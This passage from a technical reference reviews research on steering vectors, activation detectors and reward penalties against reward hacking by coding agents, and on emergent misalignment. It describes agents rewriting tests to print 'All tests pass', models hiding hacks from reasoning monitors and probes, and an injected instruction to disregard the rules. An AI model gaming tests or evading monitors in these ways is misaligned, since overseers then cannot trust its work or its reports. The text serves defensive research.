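u = (v̂_hack − v̂_decline) / ‖v̂_hack − v̂_decline‖

The subtraction matters because the hacking and declining vectors overlap, with a cosine of 0.35. Both behaviours tend to occur late in a stretch of reasoning, when the agent has to decide what to do about a test it can't pass. For two vectors of equal length, the difference is perpendicular to the sum, so u contains none of the component they share equally. It should capture the choice between cheating and not cheating, along with anything else that differs between the two kinds of sentence.

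Five of the 24 rollouts had no sentence marked as hacking, so v_hack comes from 19 rollouts. That's a small sample for estimating a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, although each rollout supplies many sentences.

Meek and colleagues also examined the projection onto u in the tokens before the agent writes cheating code. The highest value over those tokens predicted a hack better than the average did, so they tried a cap, which affects only the peaks.

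### Training a vector on what the model should have said

Their second kind of vector is an optimised one, made with an extended version of a method that Dunefsky and Cohan introduced in 2025.

The completions to suppress were 108 sentences in which the model committed to a hack, taken from 13 of the 24 rollouts. For each one, the team wrote six completions to promote. All six reject cheating, and most add that if the task is impossible, the model should honestly submit what it has.

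Write x for the prompt and the reasoning so far, y for a completion with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and p_v for the model's probabilities with the vector v in place. The losses for a promoted and a suppressed completion are

L⁺ = −Σ log p_v(yₖ | x, earlier tokens of y)

L⁻ = −Σ log(1 − p_v(yₖ | x, earlier tokens of y))

The first falls as the promoted tokens become more likely, and the second falls as the suppressed tokens become less likely. Training minimises

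J(v) = Σ max(0, L⁻ − λ)² + Σ max(0, L⁺ − λ)²

where the first sum covers the suppressed completions and the second covers the promoted ones. The stopping target λ was 5. Once a completion's loss falls below 5, it contributes nothing more, unless later changes to the vector push its loss back up.

A promoted sentence reaches the target loss of 5 when the model gives the whole sentence a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. For a sentence of 20 tokens, that is an average of about 78% per token. A suppressed sentence of 20 tokens has a loss of 13.9 if the model gives each token a probability of 50%, and 32.2 if it gives each token 20%. Training would keep lowering the sentence's probability in the first case but not in the second.

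Meek and colleagues found it useful to set a target for the loss. Without one, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss on easy examples long after they had stopped mattering, and a vector pushed that far can make the text incoherent. They trained one vector while adding it and another while applying a cap, so that training matched how each vector would later be used.

### Results on new coding tasks

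The table shows the main results for a few of the strengths that Meek and colleagues tried with each method. An "honest submission" means the agent ended the run by submitting a genuine attempt. The last column gives results on the same tasks with their original tests.

| Method | Hacked | Honest submission | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference in means, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
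| Difference in means, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Difference in means, add −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised vector, add 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, add 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Steering had a large effect on new prompts from the same source, which is the first level of transfer. The unsteered model cheated in 16 of 60 runs. With the best steering settings, it cheated in none of 60, and the 90% interval for its cheating rate goes up to 4%.

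The differences between the successful methods are much less certain. The written rules allowed one hack in 60 runs, which is not statistically different from none. The optimised vector's solve rate of 82% is only four runs above the baseline, and the rate was 77% at a slightly lower strength and 72% at a slightly higher one, so these results don't show that the vector improves programming. The interval around each solve rate extends about ten points either way, so the control could also easily fail to detect a modest loss of ability. With a cap, the optimised vector solved between 63% and 70% of the original tasks at all three thresholds, which is weak evidence of some loss.

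The case for capping also looks weaker here than one might expect. With a cap at 0, the hack rate was still 10%, and the team had to lower the threshold to −12 before the hacks disappeared. A lower threshold changes more of the model's ordinary reasoning, which a cap is supposed to avoid. Simply adding −6 did just as well on both hacking and solving.

These interventions all act on the tokens of the model's own reasoning, which may not be the best place to intervene. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, steering the activations on the prompt led to fewer hacks and better accuracy than steering those on the response.

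### The push to finish

Steering against u also nudges the agent towards finishing the task, as noted earlier, because declining sentences tend to come just before it submits.

Meek and colleagues measured this by building a separate direction, e, for being about to act. In stretches of reasoning with no hacking or declining, they compared tokens shortly before a tool call with tokens more than 200 positions before it. They matched the two groups by position in the reasoning, so that e would not simply track how far the reasoning had got. The cosine between e and u was −0.24. Pushing against u therefore also pushes the model towards acting, and an addition of −6 along u moves the activation about 1.4 along e.

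Submitting early could matter a lot on an impossible task, because an agent that keeps trying to pass a contradictory test will eventually run out of honest options, while one that submits early stops before then. Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest that this happens. On conflicting tasks from real software projects, letting agents submit several times raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Giving them a way to stop and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Some of the benefit of steering might also come from agents stopping sooner.

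This probably isn't the whole explanation. If the vector mainly made the agent hand in whatever it had, the solve rate on the original tasks should have fallen, but it stayed at 77% with an addition of −6. The agent also had to keep avoiding hacks after an honest attempt failed. The test system reported the failure and let it try again, up to ten times, and a run with a hack at any later point didn't count as honest.

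A more direct test would be to remove the component of u along e and steer with the rest. Meek and colleagues computed this vector and found that it still resembled words such as "trick" and "disguised", but they didn't steer with it. Until someone runs that test, it's unclear how much of the fall in hacking comes from reluctance to cheat and how much from readiness to stop.

The problem is more obvious for the optimised vector, because its promoted sentences contain the instruction to submit. Its honest-submission rate of 95% therefore partly measures how well the training worked on that instruction.

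### Written rules against steering

The written rules performed about as well as the best steering vectors, and they required no labelled rollouts or access to the model's activations. The nine rules forbid things like hard-coding the expected outputs, and tell the model to report an impossible test instead of gaming it. The prompt also tells the model to check its plan against the rules after every failed test run.

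Meek and colleagues also turned the rules into a vector by contrasting sentences where the model cited the rules in its reasoning with the rest of the same rollout. Adding this vector to a model that had no rules in its prompt cut hacking to 3%, with a solve rate of 72% at the lower of two strengths. Using the vector as a floor worked less well, and 10% of runs still contained a hack at the highest setting.

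The researchers argue that steering is still useful because prompts are fragile. To show this, they kept the rules and added a sentence to the user's message stating that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule that got in the way. This undid most of the reduction in hacking, even though one of the nine principles was to treat such instructions as void.

But they tested the adversarial instruction only on the model with written rules, not on any steered model. The experiment therefore shows that the rules are fragile, but not whether steering is less fragile.

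There is reason to think steering would withstand changes to the prompt, since a user can't switch off a vector by writing a sentence, and a cap limits the projection whatever the prompt contains. But the prompt also changes the activations that the vector acts on. If the owner of a task has openly asked for the tests to pass by any means, the model may no longer treat special-casing as a trick, and a direction built from sentences about tricks might not capture it. This is speculation, but a small experiment could test it, using the same 30 tasks, the same extra sentence and a cap at −16.

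Meek and colleagues also expect written rules to become less effective over long contexts, as the model loses track of its instructions or the system summarises them away. Their results show little sign of this so far. The rules kept hacking to 2% in rollouts of up to 120 turns, although the repeated checks required by the prompt may have helped remind the model of them.

Rules don't work equally well on every model, which is the better argument against relying on them. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest, which told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description, cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% but o3's only to 33%. The effect of steering might vary between models just as much, and results from a single model can't show whether it does.

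### From code to other kinds of task

Meek and colleagues used School of Reward Hacks, a dataset by Taylor and colleagues, for transfer at the second level. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes it as 1,073 tasks of 35 types, and only 100 of the tasks involve code. A typical prompt asks for a piece of writing and gives an easily exploited measure for grading it. The model can exploit the measure by, for instance, stuffing the answer with keywords or flattering the grader.

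Meek and colleagues took 400 of the tasks that don't involve code, used 91 to choose new steering strengths, and tested on the other 309. For these tasks, the capability control was the share of answers that were empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

| Method | Hacked | Honest and complete | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42% | 54% | 4% |
| Difference in means, add −24 | 28% | 72% | 1% |
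| Original optimised vector, add 20 | 23% | 67% | 11% |
| Refitted optimised vector, add 24 | 12% | 82% | 6% |
| Refitted optimised vector, add 28 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The difference in means gives the clearest evidence that something carries over. The direction came entirely from an agent's reasoning about contradictory unit tests, and it cut hacking by a third in tasks with no code and no tests. The finishing problem is also less of a worry here, because each task needs only one answer and there is nothing to submit. (The drop in degenerate answers, from 4% to 1%, may still owe something to it, since a push to finish should reduce loops and cut-off answers.)

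Still, the vector only lowered the rate from 42% to 28%, even at four times the strength that reduced it to zero on code. These results don't show how the vector would have performed with the settings that worked for code.

The original optimised vector reduced hacking slightly more than the difference in means did, at a strength that had also worked on code. However, 11% of the model's answers with the optimised vector were degenerate, so fewer were honest and complete than with the difference in means.

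The refitted vector has the best result, 6%, but it is weaker evidence of transfer because Meek and colleagues designed it for these tasks and tuned its strength on examples from them. The original target sentences told the model to submit its work, which made no sense here, so they wrote six new ones that only express a refusal to cheat, such as "I should not cheat here", and trained a new vector on them. They say that the new sentences gave better results.

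There is still some transfer, because the sentences to suppress came from coding rollouts and no prompt from School of Reward Hacks was used in training. At the strengths above, the original optimised vector and the one with rewritten targets both produced 11% degenerate answers, but the original hacked 23% of the time and the other 6%. The choice of target sentences evidently makes a big difference. That helps anyone who can rewrite the targets for each new kind of task, but it is better evidence that the method adapts well than that a finished vector carries over.

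The results also include no comparison between steering and written rules on these prompts. The new target sentences are close to what one might write in a prompt, so it would be useful to know whether prompting works as well as steering.

### Lies in short stories

Cheating on a test and lying to a person are different failures, but both involve deception, so a steering direction for one might affect the other. Meek and colleagues tested this third level of transfer using fiction. They adapted an idea from Bergen and colleagues, who had steered a model towards hacking while it wrote stories about someone taking a test.

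Qwen3.5-27B wrote 20 stories for each of six prompts at each of nine steering strengths. In each prompt, someone asks the main character a direct question, and an honest answer would hurt the character's interests. For example, a man whose stereo broke just after the warranty ended has to say whether it was working before he posted it. GLM-5 judged whether the character lied in each story.

Steering towards hacking at a strength of +16 clearly raised the share of stories in which the character lied, from 33% without steering to 56%. Steering away from hacking, as a safety measure would, lowered it only to 27%. With 120 stories at each strength, a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

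The effect also varied widely between stories, which the average doesn't show. In a story about a loaf of rye bread that a man's parents secretly took home from a dinner, steering away from hacking reduced lying from 35% to 10%. In another, about a job candidate with an inflated résumé, the same steering increased lying from 70% to 90%.

So u seems to have some connection with dishonesty in general, but there is only weak evidence that steering against it makes anything more honest. A character's lie in a story is also very different from a model lying to its user, since a model might write a dishonest character well and never deceive anyone.

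### A second model, and what detectors miss

All of these steering results come from one model, and the difference-in-means and optimised vectors each used at most 24 rollouts. The closest thing to a replication is *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026), which studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in a coding environment whose grader has known flaws. The original model almost never exploits these flaws, but a version trained further with reinforcement learning in that environment often does.

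Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their detector before looking at the version of the model that cheats. They had another model write three kinds of reasoning: some that leads to an exploit, some that includes a possible exploit but ends in an honest solution, and some that includes no exploit at all. They fed these to the original model and trained a small network on its activations to give each token a hacking score between 0 and 1. The network uses the activations for all the tokens so far, unlike a fixed direction, which applies to one token at a time.

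They then ran this detector, unchanged, on the version that cheats. Whenever the detector's score went above 0.5, they shifted the current activation in whatever direction would lower the score. On 64 problems, the number of hacks fell from 24 to zero. The model kept all 12 of its honest passes and gained two more, but more of its responses ended without an answer.

This is first-level transfer in terms of the task, but the detector also worked after the model's weights changed, which Meek and colleagues didn't test. As with loops, invented examples were good enough to build it. The side effect is the opposite of the push to finish, possibly because the invented examples of cheating and of honest work both ended in an answer, so they didn't differ in readiness to finish. A model that can't take the shortcut may then work on a hard problem until it runs out of tokens.

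Steering only when a detector fires depends on the detector being right, and detectors can be very accurate on familiar prompts. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at coding problems by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that encouraged shortcuts. They scored each token from its activations at two layers and averaged the eight highest scores, consistent with the finding that peaks are more informative than averages. Among attempts at the same problem, these scores separated shortcuts from honest work with an average AUROC of 0.987. Adding simple features of the finished code raised it to 0.997.

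In the same study, Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on shortcuts that fooled the grader, and counted failed attempts as honest. Where the agent could edit the tests, most of these detectors gave attempted shortcuts lower cheating scores than honest work. A vector built from failing examples labelled this way could represent success at cheating and miss the attempt.

Detectors also lose accuracy on cases unlike their training data. When Jiang and colleagues excluded test tampering from the training data, their detectors scored only 0.76 to 0.82 at detecting it. In a different coding environment, the version that did best during development fell to 0.634, while another version reached 0.917.

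Even a correct reading of the model's state may not predict what it does next. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on varying amounts of School of Reward Hacks data and placed them in a text-based household game that had added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. The Qwen model trained only on hacking data had the highest average hacking score, 0.97, but chose an exploit in only 1.9% of its steps. A model trained on a mixture of hacking and ordinary data had a lower score, 0.89, and chose an exploit in 45% of its steps.

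Steering against the hacking direction reduced cheating in some of the mixed models. Constant steering gave the largest reductions, and steering only when the score was above a threshold worked less reliably. That makes sense if a high score reflects a general readiness to cheat, which leads to a hack only when the situation allows it.

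## Reward hacking that develops during training

The agent in the last section had already learned to cheat when Meek and colleagues began steering it. Models often learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If cheating earns a high score, the model learns to cheat. Developers might also be able to use a failure direction at this earlier stage, to detect attempts that look like cheating and reduce their reward before the model learns from them.

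Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tried this on small models that could rewrite their own tests. The two main models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. The tasks were medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode.

### Rewards relative to a group

Wu and Tang used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO turns this into an advantage,

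Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes the tokens of a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A solution earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. If 15 of the 16 solutions compile but fail the tests, and one passes, the mean reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The passing solution then has an advantage of 3.9, and each of the others has −0.26. That one success dominates what the model learns from the problem, and the formula gives it the same advantage however it passed the tests.

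The models could cheat because they had write access to run_tests(), the function that checks their code. A solution could include its own version of the function, which would replace the real tests. The prompt never suggested this.

### Failed hacks, retreat and return

In roughly the first 10 training steps, the model rewrote the tests in many of its solutions, but most of these attempts failed because its code didn't pass its own tests. In one example from step 5, the problem was to decide whether two strings are one edit apart. One of the model's new tests wrongly expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", so the code failed that test when it correctly returned "yes".

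From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but this time their versions checked nothing. A typical one, from step 100, only printed "All tests pass" and earned the full reward of 3.5. Successful hacks dominated the rest of training. Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in both models across five random seeds.

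They call the opening phase "failed hacking", which may be too harsh. Tests that can reject the model's own code are a poor way to cheat, and the models may have been adding tests as programmers often do. The early attempts also don't seem necessary for the later hacking. *Steering RL Training* (Ariahw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used a very similar set-up with Qwen3-4B, which hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its solutions before training. It still found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model hacked about 79% of the time.

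Wu and Tang attribute Phi and Llama's return to rewriting tests to honest solutions having earned too little reward. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to it.

Easier problems might differ in other ways, so Wu and Tang also kept the problems fixed and limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. Each step produced 256 solutions, and they lowered the limit on correct ones from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This is good evidence, because only the amount of honest reward changed.

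The advantage formula suggests why this happens. A hack that is the only success in its group has an advantage of 3.9, as in the example above. If half the group passes, each success has an advantage of only 1, and honest solutions receive it too. Choosing problems that a model can sometimes solve should therefore reduce the pressure to cheat, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

### A direction built without any code

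Wu and Tang looked for hacking in the activations with a "shortcut" direction they built from pairs of sentences about other subjects. In one pair, both sentences mention a metric that rewards closing support tickets, but one speaker decides to close tickets without fixing anything and the other decides to fix the underlying problem. Other pairs concern customer surveys or an evaluator that searches for keywords.

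The direction is the difference in mean activations over 60 such pairs, taken at each sentence's last token from layers 60 to 75% of the way through the model. It correctly ordered all 20 pairs that Wu and Tang had held back. When they projected activations from the coding rollouts onto it, the scores separated hacking from non-hacking rollouts with an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions representing verbosity, formality and code style. Directions built the same way for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking much less closely.

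This is transfer at the second level, to other tasks that show the same failure. A sentence about support tickets is very different from a Python function, but the two have more in common than the phrase "general sentences" suggests. Although the sentences don't mention programming, they describe gaming a metric, which is exactly what the models later did. The deception direction did worse even though hacking involves some deception, so a related concept may not be enough.

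Some of the separation could also come from timing. Shortcut scores rose during training and most successful hacks came late, so hacks could score higher than honest solutions when steps are pooled, even if the two scored alike within each step. Scores stayed flat in models without write access, which rules out a general drift from training but not a drift caused by learning to hack. It would be better to compare solutions to the same problem at the same step, since a training penalty depends on that comparison.

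### Removing the direction or cutting the reward

Wu and Tang used the direction in two ways. One was to cap the projection onto it at zero, removing any positive projection while the model wrote its training solutions. This applies steering during reinforcement learning. The next section covers steering during supervised fine-tuning.

The other left the activations alone and changed the reward. Write s for a solution's projection onto the shortcut direction. Wu and Tang standardised it within the group,

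z = (s − mean of s) / max(standard deviation of s, 0.1)

and then discounted the reward of solutions with above-average scores:

r′ = r × (1 − α S(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as z increases. The advantages come from r′ instead of r. A simpler version subtracts a penalty, r′ = r − α max(z, 0). Both used α = 2 in the main experiments.

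As another comparison, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judge whether each solution seemed to exploit the evaluator, then penalised the solutions it flagged. The table shows how often the trained models hacked new LeetCode problems when they had write access, and how many problems they solved without it.

| Training | Phi hacked | Phi solved | Llama hacked | Llama solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
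| Write access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Cap at zero | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Discounted reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The discount worked best for both models and restored most of the programming ability they had lost by learning to hack. It also worked on two newer models, reducing hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. The share of LeetCode problems they solved rose from 11.5% to 20.1% and from 14.0% to 24.5%, respectively. With the subtracted penalty, these two models still hacked 47.9% and 44.0% of the time. Wu and Tang didn't try the cap or the judge on them.

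At α = 2, the discount multiplier is negative for every solution with an above-average score, because S(z) is above one half whenever z is positive. The reward for a successful hack with z = 1 falls from 3.5 to −1.6. At α = 1 it would fall only to 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. That probably explains why Phi still hacked 84.0% of the time at that setting. The subtracted penalty has the same weakness at α = 2, where the hack's reward is still 1.5.

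A correct, honest solution whose score is slightly above average also loses its whole reward. This barely hurt learning. Without write access, Phi solved 15.0% of problems when trained with the discount and 15.2% when trained without it. Learning may have held up because honest solutions with below-average scores keep their full reward.

The more serious limitation is that z is relative to the group. If all 16 solutions are hacks, some will still score below the group's average and keep the full 3.5. The discount can steer a mixed group towards honest solutions, but it can't do much once hacks dominate the group. This may partly explain why hacking stayed well above the rate for models without write access.

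### Is the cap a fair comparison?

Wu and Tang conclude that changing the training signal is more robust than steering. They argue that a model in training can learn to get around a blocked direction. This is plausible because any hack that succeeds despite the steering still earns its full reward, so training makes that kind of hack more likely. A fully trained agent can't adapt this way because its weights no longer change.

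But they tuned α on Phi and tried the cap at only one threshold. When Meek and colleagues capped a finished agent at 0, it also kept hacking in some runs, and they had to lower the cap well below zero to stop it. A lower cap might have worked much better here too, so the gap between 72.3% and 24.9% shows only that the discount beats a fairly weak cap.

The judge came within 7 to 9 points of the discount and far outperformed the subtracted penalty, without access to the model's activations. Wu and Tang say that the judge, like the cap, acts only at inference time, but they also describe it as penalising solutions during training, so their explanation doesn't fit it. The gap between the judge and the discount is also not large for this kind of experiment. Ariahw and colleagues found that results varied so much between training runs that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion.

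It is also unclear which tokens the score comes from. Wu and Tang write that they read it at the last token of the prompt. But a model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so all 16 solutions to a problem would have the same score. Every z would be 0 and the discount would never apply. Since the discount clearly had an effect, they probably read the score from the solution itself, and elsewhere they describe projecting each rollout's activations. Anyone reproducing the method will have to decide which tokens to use.

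### Learning to cheat without showing it

A model that loses reward when an internal signal of reward hacking is high can avoid the penalty by no longer hacking, or by hacking in a way that doesn't raise the signal. The second outcome is worse than having no penalty, because the model still hacks and the signal no longer detects it.

As a precaution, Wu and Tang made their penalty one-sided, so a low score earns no bonus. But a hack with a below-average score keeps its full reward, so the model still has an incentive to find hacks that score low. They also found that the shortcut direction barely moved during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the versions built before and after. However, they measured this in models trained without the penalty, which had no incentive to change the direction.

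Still, Wu and Tang counted hacks by what the code did to the tests, so the fall from 99.9% to 24.9% shows that the penalty reduced actual cheating and did not just hide it. If the remaining hacks score much lower on the shortcut direction than hacks from an unpenalised model, then the training also taught some evasion. That comparison would be useful and easy to make.

Google has seen something similar with written reasoning, a signal that people can read. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2%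 to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline.

Hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth, assuming the 26% rise is in the number of hacks.

Activations may be harder to disguise than words. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still write the same code, but it may need some internal representation of the shortcut to take it. Wu and Tang's penalty also acts only through the reward, so training never adjusts the weights directly to lower the score. The model has to produce a low-scoring hack by chance before training can reinforce it.

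Ariahw and colleagues ran the best available test of such a penalty. They trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the original model's activations for hacking and honest solutions. During reinforcement learning, they penalised any solution the probe flagged by an amount equal to the reward for a correct answer. The final hacking rate was 0% in all three training runs.

The probe was right about only 80% of solutions during training, but it prevented hacking better than a detector that Ariahw and colleagues made by randomly flipping 10% of the correct labels. One of that detector's three runs broke out into hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. They suggest that the probe may pick up precursors of hacking. A simpler explanation may be that the two detectors made different kinds of errors. No run with the probe penalty contained more than three successful hacks, so nearly all of the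 probe's errors must have been false alarms. Randomly flipped labels also let real hacks through, and a few rewarded hacks can be enough to start a breakout. The results from their judge model fit this explanation. The judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty still protected against hacking, although the trained model learned less about programming.

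Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B, and without intervention it hacked at about the same rate in both studies. It still hacked 18.1% of the time with the discount, compared with 0% with the probe penalty. The studies differ in other details, but the probe had the clear advantages of learning from labelled examples of this hack and of producing flags that didn't depend on how many other solutions in the group were hacks. Wu and Tang left probes out of their comparison because probes need labelled examples. The shortcut direction is available before anyone has seen the hack, which may justify some loss of accuracy.

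Neither method has been tested on other kinds of reward hack. Wu and Tang also ran tests on two more programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, but the models had no write access, so the results measure ability and not cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) introduces environments that would suit a harder test, including a medical chat where Qwen3-4B can earn reward through sycophancy. If a shortcut direction reduced sycophancy there without new examples, that would be much stronger evidence that it represents reward hacking in general.

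Ariahw and colleagues found hints of evasion, mostly where a detector was failing anyway. Detector accuracy fell by about 16 points over training in the runs that ended in hacking, but changed little in the others. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. In another, where the model got past the probe, its later solutions contained more superfluous comments and misleading explanations of the code.

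There were too few of these runs to establish a cause, and accuracy can fall without any evasion. If a detector is worse at recognising hacks than honest solutions, its accuracy will drop as hacks become more common, even if each hack looks the same as before. A model might also stop representing hacking as a shortcut once hacking becomes routine. Wu and Tang's results count against this last possibility, at least for their models, because the shortcut scores rose along with hacking when there was no penalty.

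## Harmful character traits after narrow fine-tuning

A model that cheats because cheating earned a reward has learned what its training encouraged. Supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make a set of example answers more likely, can also cause harmful behaviour that the examples don't contain. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

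The change depended on how the insecure code was presented. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a wider set of 48.

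Most later studies copy the scoring method. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the misalignment rate for the same answers can shift substantially with a different judge or threshold, so it's safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

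Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, including malicious ones. Shifting towards a malicious character is an easy way to fit the new examples because it makes bad advice more likely, but it also brings the character's other habits.

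### Turning a description of a trait into a vector

If a character trait lies along a direction, a developer could find the direction before any model goes wrong. Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). Lambert (2026) sets out the steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook:

1. The developer names a trait and describes it in a sentence.
2. A strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair brings out the trait and the other suppresses it.
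3. The target model answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
4. For each answer, the developer averages the activations over all its tokens, then takes the difference in means between the two groups of answers.
5. The developer steers with the vector from each layer and keeps the one with the strongest effect.

Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). They calculate a direction for each trait using the standard method from the start of this reference, but the only human input is a description of the trait. Projecting the model's activation at the last token of a prompt onto this direction also predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait.

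Like any difference in means, the vector also includes whatever else separates the two groups, such as a more theatrical style when the model is told to be evil. Nadaf avoids this by having the model write one answer under a neutral prompt, then feeding that answer back to it twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Since the answer is identical, any difference in the model's activations on it must come from the description.

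### Adding the trait during training

One way to use a persona vector is to subtract it from the model after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This is counterintuitive, because adding the vector pushes the model towards the bad trait while it learns.

A simplified example shows why it can work. Let p be the model's projection onto the trait direction before training, and p* the projection at which it would best fit the training examples. Training changes the weights so that they add a shift w, and the developer adds a fixed amount c. If the only thing that matters is the distance from p*, training minimises

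L(w) = ½(p + w + c − p*)²

The minimum is at w = p* − p − c. When the developer removes c, the model's projection is p + w = p* − c.

Suppose p is 1 and p* is 5. Without steering, the weights learn a shift of 4 and the model ends at 5. If the developer adds 4, the projection is already 5, so the weights have nothing to learn along this direction and the model returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the developer adds only 2, the weights learn the other 2 and the model ends at 3 after the vector is removed.

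Real training can also produce the same answers in ways this example ignores, so the protection could be weaker. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured the protection on three models. They fine-tuned each one on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination, with vectors of increasing strength. Ordinary fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34% in the original models to 89–100%. The table shows the scores after fine-tuning with the strongest vector.

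| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

The vector prevented some of the change, but most of these models remained far more sycophantic or prone to hallucination than before fine-tuning. General ability changed little, with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, varying by at most 2.1 points as the vector's strength changed. The answers also stayed coherent.

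In the same study, Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the original models while they answered, and trait scores were below 6%. These scores look much better, but the original models had little of the trait to begin with, so the result is little evidence of whether this method can repair a fine-tuned model. Subtracting the hallucination vector at the highest strength also reduced Llama's coherence to 40%.

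The hallucination vector had a larger effect on a different failure, compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models much more willing to comply, and adding the vector during training largely prevented this. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, Llama complied with 22.0% when trained with the strongest vector and 61.0% when trained without it. For the smaller Qwen, the figures were 4.4% and 72.3%. This is transfer at the third level, to a different but related failure, although each figure comes from a single training run. The sycophancy vector had small effects that varied with the model and the test.

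### Removing the direction during training

Another approach, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes a direction throughout fine-tuning. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in July 2025. In the example above, removal sets the projection to zero whatever the value of w. Changing w then has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent on that loss leaves w unchanged.

Nadaf tested the same idea on Qwen2.5-14B, using a small set of directions, called a subspace, instead of a single vector. The directions came from the model before any harmful fine-tuning. With no subspace removed, the model fine-tuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the subspace during training reduced this to zero on all 83 groups of test prompts, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

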